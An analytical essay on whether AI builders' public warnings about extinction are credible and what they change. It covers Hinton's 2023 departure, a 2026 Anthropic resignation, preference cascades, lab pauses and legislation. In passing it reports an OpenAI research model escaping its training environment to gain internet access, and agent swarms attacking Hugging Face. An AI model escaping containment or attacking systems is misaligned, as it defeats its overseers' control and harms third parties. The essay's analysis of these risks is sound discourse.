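Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI may kill people even if AI bosses are trying to fool them. A bad motive makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, it makes sense to ignore the warning and look at other evidence. People who conclude that the danger must be fake let the company influence their beliefs too much, as do people who trust every warning.

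The objection also applies much better to Altman, who has a product to sell, than to Hinton or Tallinn. Hinton sold his company in 2013 and has no obvious commercial reason to alarm anyone, and Tallinn is asking governments to halt work that makes his shares valuable. It is also unclear whether such warnings work as advertising, since warnings from company heads did not move the conservatives in the Engagious groups.

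### Attention to present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as unfair decisions by automated systems. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) complained that coverage of Coxon's resignation hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. He thought the press was ignoring a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies meant to protect the public.

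Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

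In another test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tried out messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Founders who warn of existential risk to get people to act may be choosing the least effective subject.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that alarm crowds other worries out of people's minds. Bode's complaint, however, is about newspapers, which have limited space. Legislators also have limited time, and adding a second hearing is harder for a parliamentary committee than taking on a second worry is for a reader. Participants in the experiments didn't have to choose which hearings to hold, what to fund or what to put on a front page.

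### The critics who spoke first

*The Prodigal Techbro*, a 2020 essay by the Irish technology policy writer Maria Farrell, is about technology executives who suddenly find their former employers toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. Farrell compares them to the biblical son who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast, while his hard-working brother complains that he was never given even a goat. The executives receive book deals, speaking invitations and think-tank money. She thought most of them meant well, but asked why they should get authority as well as forgiveness when activists had done the same work for years with little reward.

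She advised the prodigals to read the existing research, join organizations already working on the problem, and pass on invitations to people who had suffered for speaking out earlier. A person can admit regret without doing any of this. Palihapitiya, for example, got worldwide attention for his remarks about Facebook and went back to investing.

Hinton faced the same criticism within days of leaving Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job there in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 about earlier critics at Google, he said their concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious".

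Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, had helped organize a mass walkout at Google in 2018 and left Google the following year. She told Fast Company that Hinton was on a "redemption tour" and had not shown up when Gebru and others were taking real risks early in their careers. In an interview with The Guardian that month, Gebru herself objected to talk of superintelligence in general. She said such talk treats a tool as if it were responsible for what happens, which lets the people who build it for profit escape blame.

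Whittaker's complaint is a fair judgment of Hinton's past conduct. He was one of the most respected people at Google, and his support in 2020 might have helped Gebru. His answer to CNN explains why he didn't share her priorities, but he could have defended her right to publish anyway.

If an admission is more credible when the speaker loses more by making it, Gebru should have been more credible than Hinton. She lost her job, while he left one from which he was about to retire. Yet he received far more attention, probably because he was more famous and his warning was more surprising. Levine and Valle's subjects similarly preferred the reformed drinker to the person who had never drunk. So converts can be persuasive even if Farrell is right to complain that audiences reward the wrong people.

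It is harder to show that Hinton displaced anyone. Journalists who began covering AI because of him may have later interviewed Gebru, or they may have interviewed him instead of her. Gebru's objection about blame also fits some admissions better than others. Hinton's remarks about machines taking over draw attention away from companies, but Acton named himself, his customers and what he had sold.

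### Builders as forecasters

Bode also argues that AI researchers have no special knowledge of society, since they are not sociologists, anthropologists or historians. He calls them overpaid young men who found their conscience after years of making money. That is a poor description of Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. The point about expertise is better, because someone can know exactly how to train a neural network and have no idea how a government would respond to mass unemployment.

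Builders are more reliable on some subjects than on others. They may be the best witnesses available to what happened inside their own companies. Sutskever could describe Altman's conduct because he had worked with him for years. Builders also usually know far more than their audience about how a model works and what it can already do. When they predict what AI will do to humanity in twenty years, they are combining that knowledge with guesses about economics, politics and war.

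Even technical experts may not have studied the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the argument about subgoals that Hinton relies on. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. This may mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who are already worried seek them out.

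Bode makes a similar mistake when he describes the fear as one of software gaining human-level awareness. The argument about subgoals doesn't depend on awareness, just as a chess program doesn't need to be aware of anything to defend its king.

Audiences who distrust AI builders' predictions may not do better by relying on professional forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that the experts are right about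 extinction, since someone can predict a machine's abilities correctly and still be wrong about its effects.

Hinton has been fairly modest about his own figures. After Coxon put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, Hinton told the BBC it was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one, as Samrat X and Sharma reported. An audience that takes him at his word should also remember his doubt about such estimates.

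### Sam Altman's warnings

Altman is the best-known founder who voices alarm and keeps building. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In New Delhi the next month, he said he lost the most sleep over "the hypothetical idea" that OpenAI had already done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT, but he did not say he regretted the launch. Later in June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its planned AI law. The report gave listeners a reason to doubt that Altman wanted rules that would bind him, although a company can support regulation and dislike a particular bill.

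In August 2026 Altman seemed to back away from his earlier warnings about AI. A Windows Central headline combined two separate remarks he had made on a podcast. In one, he said he had been wrong about "the speed" of change, because he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software business quickly and "the economy just has so much inertia". In the other, he complained that "a lot of the people building AI" had been predicting a 25% chance of destroying the world while racing ahead anyway. He accepted some collective blame, saying AI leaders had not explained the technology well. But he did not say he had been wrong to make AI seem scary, though he had helped do so in 2023.

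Altman made the complaint while discussing a public backlash and slow adoption of AI products, and he evidently thought that frightening people had not helped. This counts against the view that alarm is good advertising.

Altman's tone changed again within weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call was the escape of the model that broke into another company's system. He said the company must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it could make a convincing case that they were safe. That month he also publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

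On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the plan would require labs to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI proposed tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower.

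Altman and Brockman wrote in a post that they would rather go without superintelligence than let people lose control of the future. But Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same post. Landymore thought the story belonged in a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow AI progress.

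The joke is unfair in one respect, because a founder can sincerely want limits while refusing to stop alone. Altman and Brockman argue that labs need shared rules because a cautious lab would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI can also point to a time when it did pause. When one of its agents broke out of a training environment in September, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost", according to the post. Outsiders can't easily check how far the pause set OpenAI back, and a company that has just lost control of an agent has other reasons to pause.

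The proposal committed OpenAI to very little. As Constantin points out, it left out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen to a lab that didn't. A founder could have written it whether they wanted to slow down or to look responsible while carrying on. Altman could make his warning much more believable by naming a limit that OpenAI's next model might reach and letting someone outside the company enforce it.

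## What admissions change: 2023 and 2026 compared

People can believe an admission without anything else changing. The two episodes most likely to show wider effects are Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, because each brought worldwide attention to a danger that others had been warning about for years. Hinton spoke about his fears the day he left. Coxon was an employee rather than a builder, but Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly answered him within a week. Either departure could have affected public attention, colleagues' willingness to speak out, company conduct, the law and people's careers.

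### Hinton and the spring of 2023

The effects of Hinton's departure are hard to isolate because so much else happened that spring. In late March the Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by Altman, Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

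The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Hinton's departure fell between the two surveys, but so did the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and many people's first conversations with a chatbot. Fear of extinction was also common before he spoke. In early April 2023, a YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-May found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the two questions differ too much to measure a change.

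Hinton's departure did not lead Google's leaders to agree with him publicly. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, thanked him and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach. Four weeks later, many other researchers signed the extinction statement, which expressed a similar fear. Hinton may have encouraged some of them, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed too, so their employees risked little by doing the same.

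The companies kept developing AI. Nine days after the news of Hinton's departure, Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in more than 180 countries and territories and announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. No frontier lab accepted the six-month pause. Altman had said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this in April, before Hinton left, and he also criticized the pause letter for lacking technical detail.

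In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, was one of the two leaders of this work, so Hinton might have had some influence on it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he expected Anthropic to develop AI more safely. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

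Coxon used "self-improving" to mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He feared this would soon produce systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people softened this in the press but expressed fear in private. Anthropic understood the stakes, he said, but was racing because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon had come to reject this argument, on which the company was founded. He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. His complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete. *An Anthropic researcher quit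 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not say the work was fake.

Critics pointed to how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which some readers may have taken to mean three years at each. In a post reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Other reports put his time at Anthropic at four months. A personal blog, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months at most. Four months is the most likely figure, because it fits the reports that his first shares were due to vest two months after he left.

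Even four months is a short time to judge a company's leaders. The short time matters less for Coxon's claim about what researchers believe, because most of his three years had been at OpenAI and colleagues soon confirmed the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, a figure that some news reports credited to Coxon. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

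Hubinger could speak with authority about the lack of a plan because his job was to make one. His 10% figure is a personal estimate with no more scientific basis than Hinton's.

### Attention

Coxon's first post reached far more people than earlier resignations had. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported 159 million views by 10 September. A copy of the post in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million two days later. *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (Slashdot, 2026) put the total above 170 million by 18 September, so about 94% of the views came in roughly the first two days.

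A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several views. Fewer people saw the rest of the thread. The post about what AI researchers privately believe had 24.1 million views, about 15% of the first post's total, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. So most people who saw the accusation probably did not see Coxon's evidence for it.

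By paddo's count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Leike was more senior and much better known than Coxon, so seniority can't explain why Coxon drew more attention. *I Agree With Jacob* attributes it to the replies, because Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said while he was still in the news. Hubinger's reply alone had 41 million views by 10 September.

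Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to timing. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground dried out during 2026 as AI became more powerful. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world.

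Both explanations are plausible, and the three resignations don't favor either one. Sharma resigned before the Hugging Face attack and got no reply like Hubinger's, while Coxon resigned after the attack and did get one. But Lambert's account explains why people who had ignored similar warnings might have read the replies at all.

Coxon also had help. Before he posted, he had arranged an exclusive interview with The Wall Street Journal. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, the interview was published 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspected that Coxon had told safety groups about his plans that day and asked them to spread the word. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a political campaign, and thought that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the posts to spread so widely.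 Hinton had also timed his announcement to fit an interview with The New York Times. Such planning can draw early attention, but people arrange exclusives every day without reaching 170 million views.

### Preference cascades

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the response to Coxon as a preference cascade, a rapid spread of public dissent in which each person who speaks out makes it easier for others who privately agree to do the same. The idea comes from the Turkish-American economist Timur Kuran, who used it in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 had surprised almost everyone. Many people had hidden their opposition to communist rule out of fear. Neither the governments nor their opponents knew how widespread the opposition was, so a few open protests could bring huge numbers into the streets.

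Kuran built on a model that the American sociologist Mark Granovetter published in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must act before that person will. Suppose ten employees at a lab have the same worry, and each has a different threshold from 0 to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

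If the second employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first employee still speaks, but nobody follows because each of the others is waiting for at least two people.

| Thresholds of the ten employees | What happens | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Each new speaker prompts the next | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Everyone else waits for a second speaker | 1 |
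| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The second employee speaks anyway, for an unrelated reason | 10 |

All ten employees are equally worried in every row, but a journalist would report a revolt in the first case and a single malcontent in the second. The number of people who speak out is a poor guide to how many agree with them. The last row shows how much one extra voice can matter. If Hubinger's reply persuaded people who had been waiting for someone senior to speak, it may have done more than Coxon's resignation to get the others to speak out.

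### Whether Coxon started one

A preference cascade requires people to have been hiding what they thought. Coxon's remark about executives who expressed fear only in private is evidence that some were. So is the public support he received from dozens of people in the industry, according to a CNN report that Slashdot summarized. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, was among them and wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival.

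But much of the dissent was already public. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, so the company's employees needed little courage to do the same. At least four of Anthropic's other founders also signed, as did John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, who helped found OpenAI.

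The statement's main text is cautious and does not mention deaths, so some signatories may still have been hiding how afraid they were, but others were open about it. In a comment published beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race". Hubinger had expressed similar fears for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so.

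Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He posted this hours before Coxon's post, so he could not have been responding to it, and his doubt seems to have been new rather than an old one he had kept quiet.

The arranged press coverage does not rule out a cascade, because Granovetter's model does not depend on whether the first person speaks on impulse or calls a newspaper beforehand. However, anyone who had agreed in advance to support Coxon was not responding to his example and should not count as part of a cascade. None of the reports suggests that Hubinger had agreed to this.

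The sudden change seems to have been more in the audience than in the speakers. People inside the labs had been warning about extinction for years, and in September 2026 the public started listening. A smaller cascade may have occurred among employees who had stayed silent or said nothing stronger than the cautious July statement. Comparing what each of them said in public before and after 8 September could test this.

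Kuran's theory is also a reason to be cautious about the agreement that follows a cascade, because people who doubt a newly popular opinion may hide their doubts, just as its supporters once hid their support. Lambert, who does not work at a frontier lab, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He also expects limits on computing power, staff and AI's own abilities to slow recursive self-improvement. An Anthropic researcher who agreed with him might have been reluctant to say so in September 2026.

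### Dario Amodei's reply

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*. In his essay, Amodei writes that two things persuaded him that AI companies must slow down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

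He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, with employee-like access, to check that it kept its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The rest of his plan depended on agreements with other companies and governments. He hoped slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two before models became critically powerful.

Coxon had said that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to Slashdot, Coxon's specific disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an end to the race. Amodei proposed seeking agreement with authoritarian governments, but only as far as possible, and warned that their compliance would be hard to verify.

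Amodei was also more critical of the industry than of his own company. He told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, a remark used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The industry includes Anthropic, but Anthropic had been warning about these risks since it opened, so he was probably thinking mostly of other companies. He came closer to an admission when he said, according to the title of a CBS News video from that weekend, that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress, but he did not conclude that founding Anthropic had been a mistake.

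Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the industry should not be regulating itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that sets the rules for slowing down might choose ones that preserve its lead. Outside evaluators can reduce that danger only if they are free to report what they find.

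### The pauses of 2026

Frontier labs did far more to slow themselves down in 2026 than in 2023. The dates don't fit well with crediting Coxon for the change, though he became the person most associated with the subject.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after Coxon resigned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,100 lab employees ask for ways to slow AI | 42 before |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | 21 before |
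| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for caution | 2 before |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 4 after |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 12 after |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | 83 after |

Coxon can't have caused anything that happened before he resigned. OpenAI's August pause, which Axios reported at the time, is especially important because it shows that a frontier lab was willing to stop some of its work before Coxon drew attention to the issue.

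OpenAI paused from 20 September to 1 October because, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model had escaped and gained limited internet access. Public anger after Coxon's resignation may have made the company quicker to pause or more willing to discuss it. But the escape, which OpenAI had to investigate, is a more immediate explanation, and the company had already paused once that summer without his resignation to prompt it.

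Coxon's effect on Amodei's essay is harder to assess. Four days is enough time to write an essay, but probably not to decide that outsiders should have employee-like access to the company. Amodei had signed the July statement, and the essay's title echoed the statement's name, so he most likely had the plan in mind already. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay, how many people read it and how quickly Altman and Musk felt they had to reply.

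Almost three months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes a steady build-up of concern the more likely cause. Coxon's resignation was part of that build-up, along with the July statement, the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's containment failure and Anthropic's own research.

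*I Agree With Jacob* dismisses Amodei's agreement with Coxon as having "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a reasonable complaint on 13 September, but the delay in November was a sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

On this estimate, only about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay becomes extra time for the world, probably in part because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during those weeks and its rivals did not have to wait. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against a world without the delay. Even so, three days is less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei had hoped for in September.

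Amodei seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough, since he paired the delay with a proposal for legislation. Mowshowitz, reviewing this second essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), found it frustrating that Amodei kept asserting, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

### Politicians and the law

Governments did much more about AI safety in the months after Hinton left Google in 2023 than they had before. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November.

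Much of this began before Hinton spoke. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, Senator Chuck Schumer had announced an effort to regulate AI in April 2023, and Britain had promised £100 million for a new AI task force a week before Hinton's departure became public. Biden also had more than one source of alarm. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

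Hinton probably helped by making concern about extinction respectable. A senator could cite him and be taken seriously. But the American gains were easy to undo, because the companies' commitments were voluntary and any president can revoke an executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Politicians responded faster to Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wrote within a day that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell".

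Sanders was already preparing his bill when Coxon resigned, and Trahan had recently introduced one. The resignation gave both an opportunity to promote their bills. Two days later Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation, but it concerned OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. An attack is much easier to investigate than a researcher's fears, because politicians can hold hearings about it and demand documents.

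Newton doubted that Sanders's bill was likely to become law. It would have banned companies from developing superintelligence, temporarily paused advanced AI development and directed the government to seek international agreements. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible federal legislation. He wanted companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and rules for pacing the whole industry.

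Anthropic and the US government took some steps without a new law. Amodei reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for other companies. The government had also moved toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures are much closer to Amodei's proposals than to Coxon's temporary ban, which suggests that policymakers found it easier to adopt ideas from a company chief who wanted to continue than an employee's call to stop.

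### Careers and the loss of cautious staff

Hinton was about to retire when he spoke out, and became a sought-after speaker on AI risk. Coxon, at 27, said he was leaving the industry. When asked whether he would start his own company, he said he had "no idea" what he was doing next. Sharma left Anthropic to study poetry. Young employees have far more of their careers to lose than a retiring laureate, although some find work at another lab or in a safety organization.

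Departures like these also change the companies. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organization gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the people who would have complained. The same could happen at a frontier lab. Suppose 8 of the 20 people who review new models would object to an unsafe release. If 4 of those 8 resign and only 20% of their replacements would object, the lab can expect about 5 objectors instead of 8. The resignations might draw attention to a real danger and still make the next unsafe release more likely.

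How much a lab loses when someone leaves depends on what they did there. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his departure took little away from Anthropic's safety research and slightly slowed the work he objected to. David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was a greater loss in this respect, because his transparency work helped outsiders judge what the company was doing. In his essay for The Atlantic, which Constantin quoted, he wrote that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

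OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That week it also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. This suggested that some caution remained at OpenAI, but it also showed why the company needed to keep people who would insist on such tests and act on the results.

Cautious people who leave one lab may stay in the field. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he continued his safety research and signed the July statement. Amodei and his co-founders gave OpenAI another competitor when they left to start Anthropic, and their departure may also have made OpenAI less careful.

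Employees told CNN that they expected to lose bargaining power as AI became able to do their jobs. A lab that needs its researchers has to listen when they threaten to quit, but it can ignore the threat once models can replace them. This gives worried employees a reason to use their influence soon. They can do so without resigning, by refusing particular work, objecting to a release or speaking publicly.

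Hubinger did the last of these, and he was valuable to Coxon's case because he had not left. Coxon could accuse Anthropic of recklessness, but critics could dismiss him as a newcomer, which they could not do with Hubinger, the head of its alignment research. If every employee who shared Coxon's fears had resigned before he did, nobody with Hubinger's knowledge would have been inside the company to confirm them.
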